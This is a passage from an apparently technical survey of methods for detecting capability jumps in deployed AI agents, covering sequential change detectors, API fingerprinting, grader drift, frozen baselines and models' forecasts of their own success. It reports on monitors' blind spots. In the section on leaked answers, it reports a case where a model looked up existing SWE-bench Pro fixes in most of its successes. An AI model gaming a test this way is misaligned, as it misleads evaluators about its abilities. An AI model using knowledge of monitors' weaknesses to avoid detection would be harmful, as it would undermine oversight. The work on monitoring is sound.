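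The method also reduced noise, mostly because it chose better questions. With 100 questions per test, the fluctuation between successive copies, relative to the overall gain, was 19.8 for plain accuracy on random questions. Adjusting for question difficulty lowered it to 17.8, and adaptive selection lowered it to 6.1. Adaptive selection also avoided nearly all questions with wrong answer keys, because they do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones.

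Calibration takes extra work, because somebody has to collect results from many models and keep the estimates up to date. The method also fails at the top of the scale, where frontier developers most need it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all questions that no earlier model has solved get the same maximum difficulty. If a new model starts solving them, the estimates can show that it is better than its predecessors but can't reliably show by how much.

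For the Meta agent, adaptive selection with several kinds of ability reduced the average error with 200 questions from 1.40 points, under the fixed selection, to 1.03. The developers still chose fixed questions, which are simpler to run and let them compare each question between runs. She and Lin advise recalibrating after any major change to the model, prompts or tools. To detect jumps, the operator should first score the changed system with the old calibration, since the new one may hide part of the gain.

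### Time and tokens

The agent's software usually records time and token counts already, so tracking them takes almost no extra work. These measurements can also keep changing after a test has saturated, because an agent that passes every task can still get faster.

Token counts are very noisy, though. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) had an agent repeat the same coding tasks many times, and in an extreme case ten identical attempts used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens. If the logarithm of the token count follows a normal distribution, that range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.66. The delay bound at γ = 10,000 is then about 17 tasks if token use falls by half and 160 if it falls by a fifth. The system could still detect a gain in efficiency from token counts sooner than it could detect a one-logit gain in ability from a saturated test. It has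 to compare token counts on the same tasks before and after, because different tasks need very different amounts of work.

The larger problem is knowing which direction of change in a measurement counts as improvement. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) estimated a correlation of −0.41 between students' ability and their speed, so more able students tended to work more slowly. Language models may show a similar pattern. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) assumes that stronger models tend to write longer reasoning, and estimates ability more precisely from accuracy and reasoning length together than from accuracy alone. But within one system, using more tokens doesn't necessarily bring more success, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found for coding agents.

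Models also differ in how their token use changes with difficulty. According to *OckBench* (2025), GPT models use more tokens as problems get harder, whereas Gemini models use about 20,000 on most problems and then jump to their limit. Some models' failed attempts use fewer tokens on harder problems. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens on the easiest problems and 54,800 on the hardest, perhaps because it abandoned lines of reasoning sooner.

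An average over solved tasks can even get worse after a jump. Suppose an agent solves 60 easy tasks in ten minutes each, then becomes able to solve 20 hard ones that take 40 minutes each. Its average time per solved task rises from 10 to 17.5 minutes, although it is no slower at anything. If the success rate rises from 60% to 80% and each attempt uses as many tokens as before, total tokens divided by solved tasks falls by a quarter, but the drop only reflects the higher success rate. Tracking the tokens used on tasks that the agent solved both before and after the jump avoids both problems.

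### Prediction loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its prediction loss on a text is the average of −ln(probability of the token that came next), so a lower loss means better predictions. Measuring this loss on a fixed text takes little work because the model reads the text only once, every token provides a measurement, and nobody has to grade an answer.

Loss on a fixed text can't reveal a capability jump that leaves the weights unchanged. New tools, notes or extra attempts may let the agent solve far more tasks while the model's loss stays the same. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

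Averaging the loss over a long text can also hide a sudden gain in one skill. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the probability of the right token there rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but the average falls by only 0.00045. Measuring the loss only on the correct answers to anchor tasks would show the change clearly. Baherwani and colleagues found sharp rises in small models with this kind of narrow measurement.

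A monitor can also record the probabilities of the tokens the model writes. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that one calculation can give both the probability of the chosen token and the spread of probability over the alternatives. These numbers measure the model's confidence, which can rise without any gain in capability.

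### Signals inside the network

The clearest evidence that internal signals can precede a jump comes from an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic may memorise its training examples and fail on new ones for a long time, then quite suddenly start getting them right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how one such network did addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The fully trained network represented numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combined them to get the answer.

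The researchers then went back through the training run and measured the network's loss when they kept only those frequencies in its output, and its loss on the training examples when they removed those frequencies. Both losses began to change well before the network did well on new sums. The network had been gradually forming its method of addition while the ordinary test showed almost no sign of it.

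A monitor using these measurements could have warned of the jump in advance, but the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network. Nobody can prepare such a measurement for a skill whose mechanism is still unknown. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues studied in 2026 are more general, but they appeared at the same time as the new abilities, so they would be more useful for confirming a jump than for predicting one.

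Other recent work uses a model's internal signals to catch errors within a single answer. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, mentions two examples. A 2025 system by Obeso and colleagues flags invented names and other entities while a model is writing, and 2026 work by Alvarez and Baheri uses changes in the model's internal state to find the first error in a chain of reasoning. Neither measures whether the model has become more capable. Such methods also require access to the network's internals, which a customer's monitor usually lacks, and new weights may change the internal patterns enough to require recalibration.

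### The cost of a poor score

A detector can lose much of the evidence in good data by reducing it to a single score. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 50% success rate, half have a 95% success rate, and its ability rises by one logit. A CUSUM that accounts for each task's difficulty has a delay bound of about 148 tasks at γ = 10,000. One that only counts passes and failures has a bound of about 188. Dropping the easy tasks lowers the bound to 83.

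Itkin gives a general formula for this loss. Let Y be what the score adds to the detector's sum after each observation. Y must be negative on average before the change and positive after it. Then find the positive number ω for which the average of e^(ωY) before the change is exactly 1. The score's information rate is

I = ω × (average of Y after the change)

and the delay is about ln γ / I. Multiplying the score by ten leaves I unchanged, because ω becomes ten times smaller. Itkin proves that I can never exceed D. It equals D only when ωY is the log-likelihood ratio itself, so any other score makes detection slower by a factor of D / I.

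Itkin applied this to hallucinations, passages in which a language model makes unsupported claims. The data were 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. Of these texts, 943 contained at least one. For each token, the detectors received 33 numbers, including the model's probability for that token and measures of whether the text contradicted its sources. These numbers carried an estimated 3.5 nats of evidence per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay would be ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

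The best detectors used a small neural network that read the text in order and kept a running summary. They caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations, and raised the alarm on those an average of 11 to 13 tokens after the hallucination started. If each miss counts as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delay for the detectors tested was 56 to 66 tokens. A detector can therefore look fast because it catches only the easy cases. Anyone who reports a delay for detecting capability jumps should also report how many jumps the detector missed.

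The estimated D is 4.5 times the learned score's information rate of 0.78 nats per token, which accounts for a delay of about 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the formula, which assumes independent scores and long delays. The 1.3-token minimum is also rough. Another way of estimating D gave a minimum of 1.6 tokens, and correlations between neighbouring tokens probably make the true minimum even higher.

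The score was difficult to improve. Rescaling the network's confidence had no effect on the information rate, as the theorem predicts, and a more flexible recalibration raised it by only 12%. Adding measurements that carried another 0.83 nats of evidence didn't help, because the trained network didn't use them. This was partly because hallucinated passages differed from ordinary ones mainly in how widely the 33 numbers varied. Differences in their averages accounted for only about 0.4 nats.

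A monitor for capability jumps could have the same problem. If an agent gets much better at some tasks and somewhat worse at others, its average score may hardly move even though its pattern of results has clearly changed. If the monitor's score captured only 1/4.5 (about 22%) of the available evidence, the bound for detecting a rise from 60% to 80% would increase from 101 tasks to about 450.

Watching for every possible change can slow detection. Itkin's detector for a shift in any direction among 64 internal values of the network took 18.1 tokens to catch a hallucination, compared with 11.5 for the single learned score. The wider search was slower because it needed a higher alarm threshold.

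### Choosing which test to run next

A monitor that tracks 100 skills can't always test all of them in every round. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, studied this problem for sensors, but it also applies to tests. (In a "bandit" problem, someone learns only about the option they choose.) In each round the monitor picks one test, sees its result, and decides whether to raise an alarm.

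They prove that the shortest possible delay depends on the most informative test, the one with the largest D for the change that has actually happened. The monitor can't identify that test in advance, so their method picks a test at random in a small share ε of the rounds. In the other rounds, it finds the change that best explains the results of the random tests so far and runs the test that would give the most evidence of that change.

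In the earlier example, detecting a rise in one skill took 114 tests of that skill, or 11,400 tasks in total, because the monitor tested 100 skills in rotation. If the skill already looks suspicious after 20 tests, the rotation has used only 2,000 tasks. The monitor can then run the remaining 94 tests of that skill in a row, for a total of about 2,100 tasks, plus any extra tests of skills that look suspicious by chance.

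The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this example might suggest. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, when false alarms are very rare, their method's delay is at most 8 / (1 − ε) times the theoretical minimum, where ε is the fraction of tests chosen at random. If a tenth of the tests are random, the limit is about nine times the minimum. To use the method, an operator must also know how each possible jump would affect the results of each test. Operators rarely know this for a new ability, which is one reason to keep some tests random.

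Testing also takes time away from useful work. Banerjee, Liu and How studied machines that act in a changing environment in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016). They found that the actions that bring the most reward are often not the ones that reveal a change soonest, and they recommend two thresholds. The machine switches to the most revealing actions when the evidence of a change passes the lower threshold, and concludes that a change has happened when the evidence passes the higher one. An AI agent could likewise spend most of its time on customers' tasks, even if these are too easy to be informative, and switch to hard anchor tasks when its results begin to look unusual.

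### Detecting learning in students

The closest human precedent comes from educational software that decides when a student has mastered a skill and can move on. A simple rule is to wait for a set number of correct answers in a row. *Sequential detection of learning in cognitive diagnosis* (Ye, Fellouris and colleagues, 2016) compared such rules with CUSUM, Shiryaev's rule and a related method in simulations, and found that the statistical methods could detect learning much faster while still controlling false alarms.

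If the agent waits for 16 passes in a row before reporting a jump, it gives a false alarm about every 8,900 tasks at a 60% success rate and takes about 173 tasks on average to notice a rise to 80%. A CUSUM that gives a false alarm every 10,000 tasks notices the same rise in about 64. CUSUM is faster because a failure subtracts only some of the evidence it has accumulated, whereas the simpler rule starts over after every failure.

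Educational software can also influence when a student masters a skill, because it chooses between teaching and testing. *Change Acceleration and Detection* (Song and Fellouris, 2017) simulates a student who has a 10% chance of mastering a skill with each teaching exercise. Mastery raises the chance of a correct answer on these exercises only from 45% to 55%, so the answers reveal little about whether the student has mastered the skill. On a separate test question, which teaches nothing, mastery raises that chance from 25% to 75%.

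The method gives teaching exercises until mastery looks likely, then switches to test questions, and returns to teaching if the answers suggest that it switched too early. With the probability of declaring mastery too early limited to 0.1%, it needed an average of 31.1 exercises and questions. Using only teaching exercises took 58.3, and the best possible strategy took 28.3. A developer training a model faces a similar choice between training further and pausing to test. Training scores alone may be a slow way to find out that the model has acquired a new skill.

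*Sequential mastery detection and Bayesian learning promotion under cognitive diagnosis models* (Ye, 2017) extends such methods with rules for choosing the next question and for limiting the share of students wrongly declared to have mastered a skill. *Two-Stage Computerized Adaptive Learning Detection* (2025) also covers mastery detection in tutoring software. Detecting mastery in students is easier in one respect, because the teacher has already decided which skill to look for. A monitor for an AI system may also need to notice a skill nobody planned to teach.

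Exam providers monitor their questions as well as their students. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, developed a method for detecting sudden changes in individual reused questions. If a question leaks, more people answer it correctly even though their ability hasn't changed. Anchor tasks can leak too, for example into a model's training data or an agent's notes, and the resulting rise in the score would look just like a jump in capability.

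## How can it tell a gain in ability from some other change?

Leaked answers, easier tasks, better prompts, a more lenient grader or more computation can all raise an agent's success rate even when the model hasn't become more capable. An alarm based on that rate alone doesn't reveal the cause.

### What else can raise the score

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much coding agents speed up AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

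Grouping tasks by length only partly controls for difficulty. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring tasks grew from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% with no change in the agent. Some of OpenAI's increase is probably a real gain, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on its own tests of public models. The success rates alone don't show how much of the increase is real.

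Computing resources can affect an agent's score even when the tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of six percentage points on one coding test between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. Technical problems can also force some tasks to be left out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a popular coding test because of infrastructure problems. If an agent can solve 300 of the 500 problems but none of the 23 omitted ones, leaving those out raises its score from 60% to about 63%.

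Leaked answers can have a larger effect. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, studied SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents fix problems in real software projects. Cursor found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successes. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

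The 63% figure overstates how much the leak inflated Opus's score. Opus looked up fixes for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points once the leak was closed, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without help. Counting suspicious transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the test with the leak closed.

Finally, the score can rise by luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and found that the score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. A good detector allows for this noise, but it can't correct for the other causes without more measurements.

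The table compares four measurements. Anchor tasks keep the same prompts throughout. The frozen copy is the old system with its old settings. It attempts the same current tasks as the new system, and the same grader scores both. The last column shows the score today's grader gives to a stored set of old answers.

| Cause | Success on current tasks | Success on anchor tasks | Lead over the frozen copy | Score of old answers |
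|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
| More computation | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Easier tasks | Rises | No change | Little change | No change |
| Better prompts from users | Rises | No change | Little change | No change |
| Leaked anchor answers | No change | Rises | No change | No change |
| More lenient grader | Rises | Rises | Little change | Rises |

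More computation produces the same pattern as a more capable model. To tell the two apart, the operator has to give the frozen copy the same increase in computation.

### Detectors that notice almost any change

A customer can test directly whether a provider has replaced the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the model the prompt "x" and requests one token of output. It relies on the fact that some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. The method averages the logarithm of each token's probability over several requests and compares the averages with earlier ones.

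The probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the server processes each request together with other customers' requests. The method therefore shuffles the old and new measurements many times and checks how often a random split produces as large a difference as the real one.

To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights once in response to one example. Across all the versions, a changed model produced a larger difference than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a method based on 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares longer responses. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost an estimated $0.14, against $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the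 longer responses. The method was less sensitive to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less (about 3,000 times less for a single step in one model).

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) every hour for over four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. The monitoring totalled 42.8 years across all endpoints, or roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so even if every alarm had been false, the false alarm rate would have been only about one per 10,000 comparisons. The number of real alarms is harder to determine. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines the wider question of whether public documentation lets outsiders tell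 when a deployed model has changed.

Most services don't reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these services that uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. To find them, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature 0, where the answer should normally stay the same. If the answers differ, the prompt is probably near a tie. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

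The researchers found such prompts for about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. On small open models, the method was about as accurate as the best alternative that doesn't need probabilities, at about a thirtieth of the cost. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

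Because the ties are specific to each model, the operator may have to search for new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out this drawback and proposes a fixed set of prompts for all models instead.

These detectors measure how much a model's output has changed, so none of them can show whether the model has become more capable. Fine-tuning could shift the probabilities after "x" by the same amount whether it improved or damaged the model's programming. One of the 37 alarms probably came from a change in how the service converts tokens into text, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Like prediction loss, these measurements also miss gains from new tools or notes, which don't affect how the model answers "x".

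These alarms are mainly useful for deciding when to run a more expensive test. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a customer who ran a full set of anchor tasks after every alarm would run it less than once a year per model. The customer would still need routine tests to catch gains from tools and memory.

### Comparing the new system with the old one

To learn whether a change matters, the operator has to score the answers. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the same prompts to a baseline model and the current one and scores each answer from 0 to 1. The test is one of the betting methods described earlier. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two models differ, then bets that the next scores will differ in the same way. The test raises an alarm when the bets have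 multiplied the starting stake by 20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

The operator can also set the test to ignore differences too small to matter. After each prompt, the test divides the gambler's wealth by e^ε, where ε is the tolerated difference, so the gambler makes money only if the models differ by more than ε. One experiment set ε to the difference that better prompting makes. Adding worked examples to the prompts of a small Llama 3 model raised its average translation score from 0.168 to 0.177, which gave an ε of about 0.0072. At that setting, the division alone halves the gambler's wealth about every 100 prompts. The researchers then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

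This test comes closer to detecting a capability jump because it uses translation scores and ignores differences no larger than prompting could cause. It would also have raised an alarm if the translations had become much worse, so the operator still has to check which model scored higher. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test needs a reliable way to score answers and can miss changes that affect very few prompts. If a new skill matters for one prompt in 1,000, a test with 4,000 prompts will include only about four that could reveal it.

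An operator can apply the same idea to customers' tasks by keeping a frozen copy of the old system and running it alongside the new one. If the tasks become easier, both systems will do better on them. Judging OpenAI's figures this way would mean running March's agents on October's tasks.

The comparison can be quick because only tasks that one system solves and the other fails provide evidence. Suppose the new system solves 25% of tasks that the old one fails, and fails 5% that the old one solves, for a net gain of 20 points. If the systems were equally good, each would succeed on about half of the tasks where their results differ, but here the new one succeeds on five out of six. Each of these tasks provides about 0.24 nats of evidence, and they make up 30% of all tasks, so the delay bound for a false-alarm interval of 10,000 tasks is about 127 tasks. That is slightly more than the 101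 tasks for a rise from 60% to 80% with a known baseline, but the operator doesn't need to know the old system's success rate.

A frozen copy of the old system can also help show what caused a gain. Suppose the old system solves 60% of tasks and the new one solves 80%. The new weights with the old tools solve 64%, and the old weights with the new tools solve 68%. The new weights alone add four points, the new tools alone add eight, and the other eight appear only when the system has both. A developer who tested the new weights with only the old tools would have seen a fifth of the gain.

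Running the old copy alongside the new system at least doubles the computation, and some tasks can't be done twice. Two agents can't both cancel the same order or reply to the same customer. If the provider withdraws the old weights, its users may also be unable to keep them. Over longer periods, the copy becomes a less reliable reference because the world changes. If a website changes its design, a copy that relied on the old layout may start to fail. The new system's lead then grows even if its abilities haven't changed since the last check.

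### If there is no old system to run

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs only a small sample of past records and doesn't require choosing in advance what to measure. Before each new record arrives, the monitor uses the stream so far to estimate what has changed, then bets that the new record will show more of that change than the past sample does. The false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as the past sample grows very large, but in the paper's experiments 30 records were enough to keep false alarms under control.

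In one version, a language model writes yes/no questions about the records. The researchers tested it on restaurant reviews in which the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The monitor learned to check whether a review mentioned ambiance, and it detected the shift faster than monitors with fixed measurements. An operator could apply this method to customers' requests alone. If the requests changed just as the success rate rose, easier tasks would be a likely explanation.

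The researchers also tested the method on an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes for doctors, using records from the 60 days before and after a known update. After the update, doctors made fewer edits to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary content. Many rheumatologists also said the notes had improved, so the scribe had probably become better. The edits alone would have been weaker evidence, because doctors may also edit less when they trust the drafts too much. Zhou and colleagues warn that the monitor may identify something that merely accompanies the real cause.

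### Anchor tasks and held-back tasks

Anchor tasks can be faulty even if their answers never leak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If that is right, any score above about 70% includes passes on broken tasks. At least 17 points of Opus's 87.1%, and about three points of its 73.0% with the leak closed, would come from such passes. A further rise at that level might show that a model has become better at guessing what faulty tests require.

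Held-back tasks are ones the developer keeps secret until they are needed. If the score on the anchor tasks rises by 20 points but the score on new held-back tasks doesn't, a leak probably caused the rise. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, similarly recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

Each held-back task is fully secret only the first time it is used, because the agent may keep notes on it and an outside provider may store the prompt. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks, and each batch has to be as hard as the last. Drawing the batches at random from one large pool makes them equally hard on average, but any particular batch may still be easier or harder. With 100 tasks in each batch and a true success rate of 60%, the scores on two batches will differ by ten points or more about one time in seven.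 The developer can reduce this problem by also running the frozen copy on the new batch.

Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the agent can find the answers while taking it. Cursor's results are a reason to control what the agent can access during the test, as well as what was in its training data.

### When the grader changes too

Many tasks have no simple right answer, so developers often use a language model to grade the answers. If the same model does the work and the grading, an update changes both. The success rate may then rise because the answers are better, the grader is more lenient, or both.

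Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how much a grader can change between versions. They had old and new versions of several models score the same research proposals, so any difference came from the grader. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 on a small test set and 0.73 on a larger one. On the larger set, the two GPT versions disagreed about whether a proposal reached the cut-off score in 33% of cases. Because graders can shift in either direction, an operator can't apply a standard correction that assumes newer ones are stricter.

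A new version of Mistral's small model failed in a different way, by giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem. A monitor that relied on this grader could miss a large gain because good and bad answers would usually get the same score.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks whether the grader has changed by having the current grader rescore, at regular intervals, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Changes in the system can't affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. In one experiment, Li replaced the grader with another version that scored answers up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used 200 stored answers and regraded one after every fifth new interaction. It detected the replacement in all 60 runs,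 typically after about 500 interactions. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after each new result, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

Li's method runs a second detector on the system's new answers. If both detectors raise an alarm at about the same time, the method attributes the alarms to a change in the grader and doesn't try to determine whether the system has changed too. That is sensible when the system and the grader are separate, but if one update changes both, a real jump in ability could be mistaken for a change in the grader alone.

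Measuring the new grader's leniency on old answers and subtracting it from the new scores can make those scores less accurate. Zhang and Yang found that the new version of Google's Gemma was stricter than its predecessor with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. If an agent's old answers were mostly weak and its new ones mostly strong, regrading the old ones would make the grader look stricter overall. The operator would then raise the new scores, which were already too high.

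Having one grader score both sets of answers is safer. Suppose the score rose from 60% to 80% after an update, but the old grader gives the new answers only 68%. By the old standard, the gain is eight points, not 20. The operator can keep a frozen copy of the grader or use a separate model that the update doesn't affect.

A frozen grader can still become unreliable. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged grader can stop agreeing with human judgement when it starts to receive new kinds of cases. An old grader may also fail to follow a much more capable system's work, and may mark a correct but unfamiliar solution as wrong. People therefore have to check a sample of its recent grades, especially after an apparent jump.

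Where possible, the operator can check the result directly instead of relying on a model's opinion. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The grader can check the airline's database for the reservation, and a new version of the model won't change what counts as success.

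## Do language models know what they can do?

A grader judges an agent's work afterwards, but the agent can also estimate beforehand how likely it is to succeed. Comparing these estimates with the results gives the monitor another signal. How useful that signal is depends on how accurately the model estimates its own abilities and whether its estimates keep up as those abilities change.

Suppose the agent's forecasts average 0.85 and its success rate is 0.60. The gap, success minus forecast, is −0.25. If the success rate jumps to 0.80 while the forecasts stay the same, the gap moves to −0.05. The agent was badly overconfident before the jump, but a stable bias doesn't interfere with the monitor, which checks only for changes in the gap.

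| What happens | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | 0.85 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Ability rises, forecasts stay the same | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Ability and forecasts both rise | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Forecasts fall, ability stays the same | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

If the forecasts rise half as much as the success rate, the gap moves by 0.10 instead of 0.20. Detection then takes about four times as long, because the evidence per task is roughly proportional to the square of the shift. This agent's forecasts can't rise by the full 0.20, because they would reach 1.05. But if another agent's forecasts rose from 0.70 to 0.90 while its success rate rose from 60% to 80%, its gap would stay at −0.10 and the jump would not show up in it.

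The opposite problem arises if a developer trains the agent to sound more modest. Its forecasts fall, and the gap looks the same as it would after a real jump. The monitor therefore has to track the forecasts as well as the gap, preferably on anchor tasks. Collecting forecasts takes little computation because the agent doesn't have to attempt the tasks. If the forecasts move, the operator still has to test whether the agent's ability has changed.

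Forecasts add information only if they differ between easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of the agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. It forecasts 95% on the easy ones and solves 80%, and it forecasts 75% on the hard ones and solves 40%. If customers start sending only easy tasks, the success rate rises from 60% to 80% although the agent is no more capable. A monitor calibrated on past results treats a 95% forecast as an 80% chance of success, so it raises no alarm. If the agent's ability rises but its forecasts don't, the delay bound for a false-alarm interval of 10,000 tasks is about 86 tasks, compared with 101 for a monitor that only counts passes.

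Researchers use a score called AUROC to measure how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The agent in this example scores 0.71.

### How accurate the forecasts are

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how well Llama, GPT and Claude models could forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, which they attempted separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most models' forecasts separated successes from failures better than chance. More capable models weren't generally better forecasters.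 Only the Claude models became less overconfident as they became more capable, and most of them still separated successes from failures less well, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models.

In another experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 software problems and updated their forecasts of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

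In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead found that confidence fell during the work. They used newer models on 100 harder problems, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance that the first would succeed. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. Confidence fell about as much on problems the model solved as on those it failed. If forecasts were collected at a different point in the task, the gap between forecast and actual success could therefore shift by 41 points with no change in ability.

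The wording of the question also affects how confident models are. When copies of GPT-5.2 Codex reviewed finished fixes, they estimated a 73% chance on average that a fix was correct, but only 35% were. Across the three models tested, telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT, that prompt cut the calibration error (the average difference between forecasts and actual success rates) from 0.42 to 0.30, while rescaling the ordinary forecasts to match the results cut it to 0.01.

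A constant bias is therefore easy to correct, but rescaling can't supply information that the forecasts lack. Forecasts the models made before any work had started had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.64. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from task to task.

Forecasts can be much better in some settings. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked the open model gpt-oss-120b to forecast whether it would solve competition mathematics problems, and measured an AUROC of 0.859. When its forecast was below 70%, they had it check and correct its own work. This approach solved 78.0% of the problems, compared with 56.3% for a single direct attempt. But the model's confidence after answering was a poor guide to which problems needed methods that use more computation, such as several copies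 working together. A model may be able to predict that it will fail on its own without being able to predict what it could do with more resources.

Models can also underestimate themselves. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote questions that they could answer. A small Llama model chose "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might pick Berlin, but it answered correctly when asked. When the models had to rank questions by how hard they would find them, the larger ones put about 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. An operator who needs anchor tasks beyond an agent's current ability therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to choose them.

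More recent models also sometimes underestimate their overall success rate. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects or reading charts. Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated its own by 18 percentage points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12. A monitor therefore can't assume that a new model has the same bias as the last one.

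### Whether models learn from their results

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models correct their forecasts after seeing how they did. They offered a model nine programming tasks, one after another. For each task it accepted, the model gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

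Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer offers as it gained experience. By the fifth offer, it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident. Even those that earned more mostly became more cautious, and only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

Forecasts that change little in response to recent results, like GPT-4.1's, are better for monitoring because they provide a fixed reference. If a model adjusts its forecasts after seeing its recent results, they may rise along with its ability and shrink the gap between forecast and performance that would signal a jump. The operator can prevent this by asking for each forecast in a new session without recent results.

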